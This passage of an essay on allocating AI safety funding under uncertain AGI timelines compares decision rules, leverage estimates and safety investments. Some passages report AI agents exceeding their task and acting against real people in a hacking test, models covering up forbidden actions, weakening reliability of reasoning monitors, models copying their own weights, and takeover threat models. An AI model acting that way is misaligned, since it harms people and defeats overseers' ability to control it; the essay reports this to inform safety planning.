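Calculating expected value requires a probability for every future, and here the recommendation depends on which probabilities the planner accepts. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) explain that other decision rules appeal because a policy that is best on someone's best guess may be poor, or even catastrophic, on other probabilities that the evidence allows. They cite the philosopher John Broome, who concedes that evidence about climate change doesn't fix the probabilities but still advises, "Stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded". A planner who has a best guess can follow that advice, but it doesn't help one who cannot choose between 42% and 53%.

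The worst-case rule needs no probabilities. It picks the programme with the highest minimum payoff, which is general capacity, with 45 points against 10 for each of the others. But it ignores every payoff except the minimum. It would rank a programme that scored 46 points in every future above general capacity, even though that programme would score 14 points lower in the early future, nine lower in the middle one and only one higher in the late one.

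Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule selects the programme with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between a programme and the best one available in the same future. General capacity falls 30 points short of the specialised programme in the early future, 5 short of foundational research in the middle future and 25 short in the late one, so its worst regret is 30. The worst regrets of the other two are 60 and 80, so general capacity is again the choice.

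Oddly, adding a programme nobody wants can change which programme this rule recommends. Suppose someone proposes a long shot that would score 140 points in the early future and nothing otherwise. General capacity's worst regret rises to 80 and the long shot's is 70, so the rule now recommends the specialised programme, whose worst regret is still 60. A planner who uses regret therefore has to be strict about which proposals are serious enough to list.

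The answer also depends on what the planner is unsure of. The worst regrets of 60, 80 and 30 allow for any of the three futures happening. If the planner trusts the range of 38% to 64% and is unsure only which figure in it is right, the relevant regret is the expected value lost by choosing the wrong programme. That loss is at most 8.4 points for general capacity, at 64%, and at most 7.2 for the specialised programme, at 38%, so the same rule now narrowly favours the specialised programme. General capacity is still the safer choice for a planner who suspects that the whole panel is wrong.

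### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making (RDM) for problems where people can't agree on the probabilities, or even on the right model. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert 2025) describes the aim of RDM as better decisions rather than better predictions. An analyst simulates each proposed plan under a very large number of assumptions, then looks for the conditions that separate the runs where the plan meets its goals from those where it fails. People then revise the plans to cope with those conditions, often by adding signs to watch for and actions to take if they appear, and run the simulations again.

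In an early application that Mogensen and Thorstad describe, David Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes, subsidies for low-emission technology, and a combination of the two across 1,611 simulated futures. They mapped which policy was preferable under different beliefs. The combination did better than taxes alone if the chance of severe climate damage and the chance that the economy departs from textbook assumptions were both at least moderate. Two officials who disagreed about those chances could use the map to see whether they also disagreed about the policy.

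RDM needs a model worth running many times. Robalino and Lempert's model had to reproduce fifty years of economic growth and energy use before they used it to explore the future. Nobody has a comparable record of how safety programmes perform as AGI approaches. For the scaling dispute, the planner's model may be little more than the nine payoffs above. Varying those payoffs exposes fragile assumptions but does not make any of them more accurate.

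RDM's developers usually recommend a robust strategy, one that does acceptably well across a wide range of plausible futures. Which programme is most robust depends on how the planner measures robustness, though general capacity seems to fit the description. The next table gives equal weight to every possible way of dividing 100% probability among the three futures and shows the share of these divisions in which each programme passes a test.

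| Test | Specialised | Foundational | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value of the three | 25% | 39% | 35% |
| Expected value of at least 50 | 33% | 47% | 83% |
| Expected value of at least 60 | 19% | 17% | 0% |

Foundational research is the best programme in the largest share of cases. General capacity is by far the most reliable way to score at least 50 points, and the specialised programme is slightly more reliable than the others for scoring at least 60. Any of the three could be called the robust choice, depending on which of these criteria the planner uses.

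Mogensen and Thorstad raise both of the problems behind this result. Counting cases treats every division of the probabilities as equally likely, which brings back the kind of probability judgement that RDM was meant to avoid. And a planner who wants robustness could just as well choose the option that is best most often, so settling for "good enough" needs a separate justification. They suggest one from voting theory, in which each division of the probabilities is like a voter. Under approval voting, people support every candidate they find acceptable, which helps broadly liked candidates against divisive ones. The analogy explains the appeal of general capacity, but it doesn't help the planner decide where to set the standard. Fifty points would be sensible if that were the least protection a government could accept. Without a reason of that kind, the planner can get any of the three answers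 by changing the standard.

Mogensen and Thorstad note that RDM is too recent for anyone to have seen how the long-term policies chosen with it turn out. It is most useful to a planner for showing which beliefs favour which programme, as the thresholds of 0.23 and 0.50 do on a small scale.

### When a better forecast is worth paying for

The recommended programme changes if the forecast moves from 42% to 53%, but not if it moves from 38% to 42% or from 53% to 64%. Better aggregation is therefore worthwhile only if it might move the forecast across a threshold at which the recommendation changes.

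The planner can estimate how much to spend on learning which probability is right. Suppose it is equally likely to be 38% or 64%. At the average, 51%, the specialised programme is worth 55.7 points and general capacity 55.1. If the planner could learn the right probability before choosing, the average payoff would rise to 59.3, a gain of 3.6 points. Spending more than about 6% of the budget would therefore be a mistake even if the answer were certain to be correct, and ten seed questions won't provide that certainty. If the two candidates were 38% and 42%, the information would be worth nothing because the planner would make the same choice either way.

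Learning which future is coming would be worth about 22 points on the same assumptions, six times as much. No method of weighting today's experts can provide that knowledge, but it will gradually emerge from events. Sarma and colleagues therefore think forecasting infrastructure is mainly valuable for helping decision-makers know what to watch and when to reconsider plans that depend on a particular timeline.

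The thresholds come from the payoffs, which are also guesses.

| Change to the example | Specialised best above | Foundational best below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Specialised pays 100 in the early future | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Specialised pays 80 in the early future | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| If not early, always middle | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| If not early, always late | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General capacity pays 10 less in every future | 0.36 | 0.36 |

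An error of ten points in one payoff can move the upper threshold from 0.50 to 0.60, and then only the 64% forecast favours the specialised programme. In the last row, general capacity is never the best choice and all four forecasts favour the specialised programme, so scoring the experts would be a waste of money. Many planners will have spent far more time on the probabilities than on the payoffs. They could often learn more by asking people who have run similar programmes what those programmes achieved.

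So far the funder has had to put all the money into one programme. Most funders can divide it, and the first million dollars in a field usually achieves more than the tenth. Suppose a programme's benefit rises with the square root of its share of the budget, so that a quarter of the money produces half the benefit, and the benefits of different programmes add up. The best split then gives each programme a share proportional to the square of its expected value. At 38%, the specialised programme gets 31% of the money, foundational research 28% and general capacity 41%. At 64%, the shares are 51%, 11% and 38%.

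A funder who can split the money no longer faces a threshold, because every change in the forecast shifts the best split a little. Mistakes also do much less harm. A funder who splits the money based on a forecast of 38% when the right figure is 64% loses about 3% of what the best split would achieve. A funder who makes the same mistake but can pick only one programme loses 13%, getting 56.4 points from general capacity instead of 64.8 from the specialised programme. Precise forecasts matter most for choices that can't be divided, such as whether to found an institute that needs fifty staff to work at all.

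### Where effort achieves most

The payoffs also depend on a judgement about how much a given amount of work can achieve if AGI comes early or late. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, calls this "leverage" and defines it as a strategy's expected impact if AI arrives on a particular schedule. Effort should follow probability multiplied by leverage. The next dollar should go towards a scenario with a 20% chance rather than one with a 60% chance if it would achieve more than three times as much in the less likely scenario.

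The usual reason for expecting high leverage in the early future is neglect, since little time remains for anyone else to do the work. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a model. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work it receives. An extra unit of work is then worth 1/x, where x is that total. The model compares AI that arrives within 20 years ("soon", which meant by 2035) with AI that arrives 20 to 70 years away ("later"):

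value of soon work ÷ value of later work = probability ratio × relevance ratio × (total later work ÷ total soon work)

Relevance measures how well people can aim their work today. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave estimates with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work that assumes AI will arrive soon is about three times as valuable as work that assumes it will arrive later, even though the researchers judged early arrival less than a quarter as likely.

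That calculation assumes that work today has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes instead that work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially, so the comparison depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate of that ratio was 3, which made the product 0.66 and later work about 1.5 times as valuable. The individual estimates varied so much that either model's result could reverse. One person thought the later problem would receive only 1.4 times as much work as the soon one, rather than ten times, which would cut the first model's result from 3.3 to 0.46. The models are better evidence for working on both problems than for prioritizing either one.

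The inputs have also changed since 2015. A 38% chance of an early arrival would raise the probability ratio from 0.22 to about 0.6. But safety work aimed at that scenario is probably less neglected than it was, which weakens the case for adding more.

A year earlier, in 2014, the philosopher Toby Ord had argued that direct research on distant risks is often worth more if done later. Because people are "nearsighted" about time, work done decades ahead may address the wrong risk or duplicate what others would have done anyway. Ord thought this could cut the work's value to less than a tenth. He thought early effort was better spent on choosing a direction, gaining skills and influence, and recruiting, because an hour of early recruitment might yield a hundred hours of later work. He made an exception for research that requires a long sequence of steps. Ord was relying on surveys that put human-level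 AI 25 to 35 years away, and later acknowledged Cotton-Barratt's argument as a major reason to do some direct work early. For a planner who gives the early future even a 38% chance, the case for direct work in that future is now stronger, because recruits would have at most nine years to produce enough work to justify the effort of recruiting them.

### The case for short timelines, and the reply

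Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists further reasons to concentrate on short timelines. If AGI is close, people can much better predict its design and which companies and governments will be involved. It is also easier to switch from urgent work to patient work than the reverse, although nobody can compress a ten-year training programme into its final year. Sarma and colleagues make the related argument that the harm could be severe if AGI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, whereas early preparation for AGI in 2050 still leaves behind useful expertise and evaluation infrastructure.

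One objection to preparing early is that it uses money and talent that could have addressed present problems, and this loss is easy to miss because nobody can count the projects that never happened. Taken far enough, the argument for preparation would justify almost any amount of precaution. It is much stronger as a case for building evaluation capacity early than for abandoning everything that takes ten years.

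Delaney also points out that people who agree about when AGI will arrive can disagree about which scenarios to work on because they disagree about how dangerous it is. Someone who thinks AGI will probably go well may believe that most of the risk lies in unusually fast scenarios and therefore concentrate on those. Someone who thinks disaster is very likely may expect the survivable scenarios to be slow ones and work on making the most of them. A panel that forecasts only arrival dates cannot settle this dispute.

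Forethought responds to the case for short timelines by arguing that avoiding an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, is worth more if the future that follows is better. The value of safety work is therefore the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of a future without takeover. Mia Taylor and William MacAskill each estimated the value of such a future for three dates by which AI research might be fully automated. They used a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means a near-best future is certain.

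| Full automation of AI research by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Forethought thinks very early automation makes it more likely that a tiny group seizes power, and late automation makes it more likely that an authoritarian state leads. By its estimates, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario is worth as much as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Researchers who can start immediately might well achieve that larger cut. Forethought doubts that funders can, because a field with two years left is short of people and can't usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars. It therefore suggests that people working directly on safety focus on the shorter end of a two-to-ten-year range, that funders focus on the longer end, and that people trying to improve the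 world after a successful transition look more than ten years ahead.

The numbers are not very reliable. The two estimates for 2027 differ almost fivefold, mostly because Taylor gives a 57% chance that people with good enough values would hold power and MacAskill gives 16%. Taylor's listed factors for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. Both say they could easily have ranked the short timeline first if they had made the estimates on another day. The formula is still useful, and its result depends on more than neglect. A planner using leverage also has to subdivide the early future, one of the three used here. If scaling succeeds, automation in 2027 and in 2035 would probably both belong to it, but Forethought gives different advice for each.

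Delaney leans towards planning for the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which AGI has a 30% chance of having arrived, while calling this very simplistic. It is a reasonable starting point for someone with no advantage in either kind of work. It should not replace the full calculation for a funder choosing between programmes, because planning for any single date ignores the payoffs if AGI arrives at another time.

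### One career and a whole field

In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, Ord now warns against basing such choices on a single date. Ord's median for AI powerful enough to take over the world is 2038, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. Ord sees a one-in-five chance that such AI arrives sooner, so the project keeps about 80% of its expected value. Urgent work is also more neglected, which further weakens the case for the book. Ord guesses that if a person's otherwise best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for both factors.

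In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), an interview from July, Ord puts the possible loss on a five-year project at 20% or even 50%, which a project with ten times the impact would easily outweigh. He also counts choosing a plan to minimise regret among the common mistakes, by which he means acting on the fear of feeling foolish when AI makes years of work obsolete. Savage's regret measures lost benefit rather than embarrassment, but Ord's objection partly applies to it too, because a person who always avoids the largest possible shortfall will pass up long projects that are better on average.

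A field can prepare for several futures at once without each member preparing for all of them. Ord compares the problem to a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others expect one in ten years. The town needs an evacuation plan now and should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, but not every engineer has to work on both.

In the square-root example, an extra dollar achieves the same in every programme when the field has the best possible split, so newcomers can go where they are most productive. If the split is not the best one, they should favour the programmes that are underfunded. Suppose the field has put 70% of its money into the specialised programme and 15% into each of the others. General capacity is then a better use of the next dollar than the specialised programme across the whole range of disputed probabilities. It achieves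 about two and a half times as much if the early future has a 38% chance, and nearly twice as much if it has a 64% chance.

To apply the rule, planners need to know what the field already does, and neither Ord nor Delaney has found a proper count. Ord thinks governments give too little attention to the possibility that general intelligence arrives early, while safety specialists may have moved from hedging against it to betting on it. Personal circumstances also matter. Delaney suggests that people already working at leading AI companies or in key government posts should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all hold the same forecast.

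A large funder's grants can change how the whole field divides its effort, and the funder also has to decide when to spend. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models a funder who controls all the money for AI risk and chooses how much to spend each year on research and on influence to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Small donors cannot move the totals much, so they can specialise as individuals do.

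### Hedging with AI shares

A funder worried that general intelligence will arrive early could also buy shares in AI companies. If AI advances quickly, the shares should rise just as safety work becomes urgent. This hedge makes sense only if the shares closely track AI progress and extra money is more useful when progress is fast.

Share returns have only weakly followed industry growth and AI progress. Between 1973 and 2013, the correlation between an American industry's revenue growth and its share returns averaged about 0.2, and it almost vanished after subtracting the movement of the whole market. From 2008 to 2021, semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with progress on AI benchmarks, hardly more than the 0.15 for the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Given such weak correlations, a broadly diversified portfolio will usually serve a funder better. The benchmark comparison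 ends in 2021, when AI was only a small part of the business of large companies such as Google. Shares in companies devoted to AI may follow progress more closely, but the funder would then profit when companies it may need to criticise do well.

The other condition is doubtful too. If Forethought is right that safety work will be short of people rather than money when AGI is close, the shares would pay out when the funder could do least with the proceeds. After a crash in AI investment, progress would be slower and the funder would have more time to spend money well, but less money to spend. Money set aside in case AGI arrives early probably does more good if it pays for hiring and training people now.

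## Which safety investments hold up across the forecasts

A funder who hires and trains people now still has to decide what they should work on. Sarma and colleagues sort policies into two classes by how much they depend on when AI transforms the world. "Robust-across-scenarios" investments are worth making whether that happens in 2030, in 2050 or through a method unlike today's. For a government, they include technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking what AI can do, and forums for international coordination. "Timeline-contingent" strategies make sense only under a particular forecast, such as strict safety requirements in the next few years if AGI is expected soon, or a wait-and-see approach to jobs if it is expected to be some way off.

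Sarma and colleagues think their robust class of investments lasts because it consists of institutions and skills rather than bets on a technical design. But a project worth doing under any forecast can still finish too late, and they concede that many of the preparations they recommend may not mature in time if the shortest forecasts are right. The class also includes safety research at AI companies, some of which applies only to language models. Planners therefore need to check separately whether each investment is robust.

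### Three tests

One test of a safety investment is how much it depends on the AI system's architecture, or basic design. Work that requires less of the system can apply to more designs. Monitoring a model's reasoning requires the model to reason in words, and studying its internal activity requires a neural network. Outside evaluation requires only a system that attempts tasks, and keeping good backups at a hospital requires nothing from the AI at all.

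Another test is whether the work will be ready in time for the early future, which runs to the end of 2035 and in which AGI could arrive as soon as next year. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the nine years from 2027 to 2035. Work begun now would be ready before AGI in 83% of cases if it took 18 months, in 44% if it took five years, and in none if it took ten.

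The remaining test is whether the work is still useful if AGI comes after 2050 or never. Usually that means it helps with existing AI. Theory is an exception, because a proof keeps its value even while nobody uses it.

An investment can pass all three tests and achieve very little. For example, posters reminding data centre staff to be careful would pass but probably change little. The likely size of the effect therefore also matters, as does whether someone else would pay for the work anyway.

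### Watching the developers

Independent evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, try to break their safeguards and inspect how the company manages risk. Developers' own reports are a poor substitute. Sarma and colleagues recall that the version of Llama 4 Maverick Meta submitted to a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. OpenAI funded the development of the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score.

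Audits should soon become common in the United States if AI companies keep their commitments. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX will hire external auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before the standards are due. The accord behind these dates is "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report reproduced in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Illinois has gone further with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, though only from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

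Access matters as much as legal force, because an auditor who sees only what the company chooses to show can confirm little. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic could withdraw the plan, but it is a better model than an annual visit.

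Evaluation does well on all three tests because it examines what a system does, whatever its design. But leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing between models within two years of release, so a funder should pay for staff and access rather than for a fixed set of questions. It is also much easier for evaluators to show that a model can do something dangerous than to show that it can't.

Incident reporting works more slowly, by letting everyone learn from one organisation's failure. In August, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which evaluates AI systems, reported that AI agents had gone well beyond their task during a test of their hacking abilities and taken sustained action against real people. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened the agents' internet access, added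 real-time monitoring and rethought the design of the tests. By 1 October, it could resume most of the paused tests. Repairs made within two months of a report are fast enough to help even if AGI is close.

But the institute has no product to sell. A company has more reason to keep an incident quiet, which is the argument for legal duties. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Even prompt reports come too late for some harms. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which describes Google DeepMind's strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) think "observe and mitigate" is right for most risks, because people can fix what they have seen go wrong, but that it fails for harms so severe that society cannot accept even one.

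Audits and incident reports also need officials who can understand them. Governments that employ technical staff can run their own tests, question an auditor's conclusions and tell a minister when a company's claim is wrong. *Radical Optionality*, which argues for building government capacity early, starts from the premise that this takes years and so can't wait until the technology exists. The experience of Britain's AI Security Institute supports this. The institute has tested models for three years, yet its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) concedes that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing risk. It now wants to help developers write better ones, but has no plan to make them compulsory. If a three-year-old institute struggles to keep up, a country that starts hiring in 2027 will contribute little in the early future unless AGI arrives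 near the end of that period.

A government can also restrict its staff to the wrong technology. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, argues that the remit of a security-focused national institute should not depend on today's model architectures. It gives the example of models trained on genomes, which someone might use to design new pathogens even though they are nothing like chatbots. LawAI also warns that too broad a definition could overstretch the institute. A sensible compromise is a broad legal remit with a short annual list of priorities.

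### Guarding the models and their possible targets

A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Shah and colleagues want to limit how many people can access the weights without someone else's approval. They would do this by building interfaces through which researchers can do their ordinary work, then hardening them. They also propose treating the AI system as an untrusted insider, with restricted permissions and constant monitoring. Much of this protection would therefore work against both a spy and a model trying to copy itself elsewhere.

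Security work depends little on architecture, because any AI system has to run on some computer. A company can change permissions within months, but computing sites take years to buy and build, and engineers who leave security until after construction may have to rebuild. Paying for secure sites is therefore most useful while companies are still designing them. Companies already have a commercial reason to protect their most valuable property, so charitable money probably does more good funding shared research on defences than paying for any one company's security.

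Security does not help with models that developers give away. It also depends on dangerous abilities appearing first in large models from a few central developers, an assumption Shah and colleagues acknowledge. If someone could assemble a dangerous system from parts that are each easy to reproduce, guarding one of the parts would not help.

Societal resilience means making the targets harder to damage. Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor argue for this approach in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. When worms spread through the early internet and caused billions of dollars in damage, companies improved their browsers and operating systems, paid outsiders to report flaws and distributed repairs faster. Nobody restricted access to computers. Automated tools have for years outperformed people at finding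 software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders gained more from them because they had deeper access to the systems being tested.

For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan point to the steps between knowing how to make a pathogen and having one. Suppliers can screen orders for synthetic biology products, governments can track dangerous materials, and trusted experts can look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, RAND, 2026) likewise treats resilience as a core part of national AI strategy.

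Forecasts of cybercrime support the claim that resilience is worthwhile in several futures. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the LEAP experts' median forecast for 2031 was $46 billion if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. The increase in the slow scenario is therefore about half the increase in the rapid one. Both forecasts may be low, because reported losses grew by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025, and even the rapid scenario implies growth of only about 22% a year.

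The history is less reassuring than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest. They accept that attackers had the advantage for a while, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still badly defended. The older tools found flaws, but a person had to turn them into attacks. AI agents can increasingly do both, so another period when attackers have the advantage could be worse.

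Some cyber defence can move quickly. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists a new service that looks for vulnerabilities in open-source software whose maintainers opt in, but hardening thousands of hospitals will take much longer. Resilience is also mainly a defence against people who misuse AI. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to Kapoor and Narayanan, the AI Futures Project argues that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, after which calculations about what it can't do will no longer matter. If that happens, patched software and screened orders may slow a hostile system but can't be relied on to stop it.

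### Methods that depend on today's models

Google DeepMind is unusually open about the assumptions behind its approach. Shah and colleagues list one they call "current paradigm continuation", that today's way of building frontier AI will remain the main route to more capable systems for the foreseeable future. They also want an "anytime" approach, which developers could put into practice at short notice. They therefore prefer methods that fit today's training process, even if those methods are unpolished. More theoretical approaches might give stronger guarantees but might not be ready.

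DeepMind's paradigm is broader than scaling as defined here. It includes large amounts of computation and data, learning and search, and new algorithms that use these more efficiently. If AGI needed one or two new ideas on top of deep learning, as Sutskever expects, it would count as a new method here but might still fall within DeepMind's paradigm. Some of DeepMind's safety methods could therefore carry over to part of the middle future, though fewer would if AGI worked quite differently.

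Oversight that relies on readable reasoning is the least likely to hold up across the forecasts. It is cheap and developers already use it, but the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. Projects that would produce results within a year or two are worth funding. A ten-year programme to perfect this kind of oversight would be hard to defend, even for someone certain that scaling leads to general intelligence.

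Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is computing from its internal activity. Anthropic's team used to aim for a full understanding of a network by breaking it into components and describing how they interact. In December, Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models were "thinking" when they did it. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. Smith and colleagues describe that change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where researchers can measure progress.

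This change improves interpretability's prospects in the early future and worsens them elsewhere. A tool that takes 18 months to build is likely to be ready in the early future, though Lindsey does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence. In later futures, a tool fitted to one generation of models may be useless for the next, whereas a general account of how networks represent ideas might apply to many designs. Two leading teams have left this long-term work, so it is also more neglected, which could make it attractive to a funder who expects the middle future. That funder should first ask why the teams left. Lindsey says a complete account has proved difficult, and more money may not make it easier.

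In alignment training, a developer takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it further, on examples and feedback, to behave as people intend. Shah and colleagues treat this as the first of two lines of defence, with monitoring and restricted permissions as the second. Only the first can support what they call bootstrapping, in which each generation of trustworthy AI helps to align the next. Monitoring and restrictions may keep a model from doing harm, but they don't ensure that it does good work on research that people can't easily check.

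The evidence on how well alignment training works is mixed. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (posting as evhub, 2025) judged most models of the time to be pretty well aligned but was still very worried about later ones. His worry looks justified given the incidents that Lindsey describes. *Teaching Claude Why*, a May 2026 study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, found that the content of the training matters a great deal. Training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training them directly on cases like those in the test also improved their test scores, but not their results in separate audits.

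For the middle future, the difficulty is that an AI system might keep learning after its release. Shah and colleagues note that a model that can substantially change its ideas while in use could lose any safety it gained from training. They leave this risk for later because they think such a model may require significant new architecture. But sceptics see the inability to keep learning as one of the main weaknesses of language models, so a new method that reached AGI would quite possibly add this ability. Research on how trained behaviour survives further learning is therefore a better investment for the middle future than further improving today's training methods.

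### Rules that count computing power

Compute-based rules place extra duties on anyone who trains a model with more than a set amount of compute, or restrict who can buy the necessary chips. Officials can apply them before a model exists, and only a few companies can afford to cross a high threshold. In the early future, the rules would cover the right systems almost by definition, because scaling means using more compute.

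Kapoor and Narayanan think any policy that depends on keeping dangerous AI scarce is brittle. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, a requirement that is hard to get around, yet limiting their spread has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. AI has no equivalent material, and they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. They consider American export controls on chips a modest measure on which reasonable people can disagree, but fear that a single advance that makes training cheaper could undo a policy that relies on one chokepoint.

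A fixed compute threshold eventually misses some capable models and covers many unremarkable ones. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. After five years, an ability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take 1/243 as many, far below the threshold. Meanwhile, if the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, a model at the threshold will use about a thousandth of the compute of the largest, and the rule will cover many unremarkable systems. Regulators can revise the number, but they would have to do so often and in the right direction. A revenue threshold, such as the $500 million in New York's law, avoids that problem, but a small company with a cheap new method would escape it.

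Whether compute rules work in the middle future depends on how much compute the new method needs, which the architecture test doesn't show by itself. The rules would hold if AGI came from an unfamiliar design that also needed vast data centres, but they would probably fail if the design learned as efficiently as a child.

### Work with long lead times

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) programme is an example of foundational theory, which is meant to hold for any design. Ordinary testing can miss rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic once in a million uses, a test of 100,000 uses has a 90% chance of finding nothing, yet a billion uses a day would produce about a thousand failures a day. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes an attempt to estimate the failure rate from the model's inner workings instead, even if nobody has seen it fail.

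The researchers would track the structure that training adds to a network, use it to improve a mathematical estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and then train the model until the estimate was acceptably low. One of their best results so far is a method for estimating the average output of simple networks with random weights on random inputs. It is more efficient than running the network many times and averaging. Trained networks have far more structure and real users' questions are not random, so the programme still needs ways to handle both. It also needs a precise mathematical definition of good behaviour.

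Winer expects a suitable estimator to exist for any architecture, but researchers still have to find each one, and they learn important new lessons every time they try a different design. If AGI were built by a new method, they would have to redo some of the work. Winer thinks the search is easy to divide among academics, and AI that can prove famous conjectures may speed it up. But AI can only prove what someone has stated exactly, and Winer admits that the centre has no clear definition of "mechanistic", the programme's central term. Theory is a weak investment if AGI arrives in 2029, but it could be among the best if AGI arrives in 2055.

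Field-building pays for fellowships, courses and first jobs in safety. Sarma and colleagues say that talent pipelines need years of steady support and that it is costly to stop and restart them whenever forecasts change. They are writing about national competitiveness and give no figures, but the same logic should apply to safety research. The lead time depends on whom the programme trains. A six-month course that turns experienced security engineers into AI security engineers could matter in 2028, while a new doctoral programme could not. Training juniors for a future in which general intelligence arrives early is also risky, since AI may take over the routine research they would have started with.

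International channels range from a telephone line between officials to a treaty with inspections. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the 272-expert Delphi study, argues that countries should coordinate because one country's rules cannot protect it from a dangerous system built in another. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, think people can keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI only if a global security arrangement keeps rival powers stable enough to work on it. The *AI 2027* team has since proposed a much more ambitious "Plan A". As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China would agree to ban runaway self-improvement and verify that both comply, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of careful work.

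A deal like that would change the probabilities of the three futures, which planners normally take as given. If it slowed AGI as well as superintelligence, theory and field-building would have time to mature, so their value depends partly on diplomacy. But verified treaties take years to negotiate, and a treaty signed in 2033 would come too late for AGI in 2030. Regular contact between technical officials takes few resources, can begin at once, would help in accidents of any kind, and is a precondition for any larger agreement.

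### The investments side by side

These ratings are rough judgements from the evidence above. They assume that work starts now.

| Investment | Survives a new architecture? | Ready for the early future? | Useful if AGI is late? | Value in the early, middle and late futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation and audits | Yes, with new tests | Yes | Yes | High, high, medium |
| Security of models and computing sites | Mostly | Software yes, new sites partly | Yes | High, high, medium |
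| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Medium, high, high |
| Technical staff in government | Yes | Existing teams yes, new teams partly | Yes | Medium, high, high |
| Societal resilience | Yes | Partly, cyber sooner than biology | Yes | Medium, high, high |
| Interpretability (practical) | Only for neural networks | Yes | Somewhat | High, medium, low |
| Oversight of readable reasoning | No | Already in use | Hardly | Medium, low, low |
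| Alignment training | Partly | Yes | For current products | High, uncertain, medium |
| Compute-based regulation | Only if training stays expensive | Yes | Less each year | Medium, uncertain, low |
| Foundational theory | Mostly | Probably not | Yes | Low, medium, high |
| Field-building | Yes | Short courses only | Yes | Low, high, high |
| International channels | Yes | Contacts yes, treaties doubtful | Yes | Medium, high, medium |

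Evaluation, security, incident reporting, government staff, resilience and international channels all rate medium or better under every forecast. These six investments detect an AI system's failures, confine it, limit the damage or help people respond, but none makes the system itself more trustworthy. A funder who bought only robust investments would therefore pay for no alignment work and would rely on others to do it. Calling the investments "robust" obscures that reliance, though it may be reasonable while AI companies spend their own money on alignment training.

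### What rival camps accept

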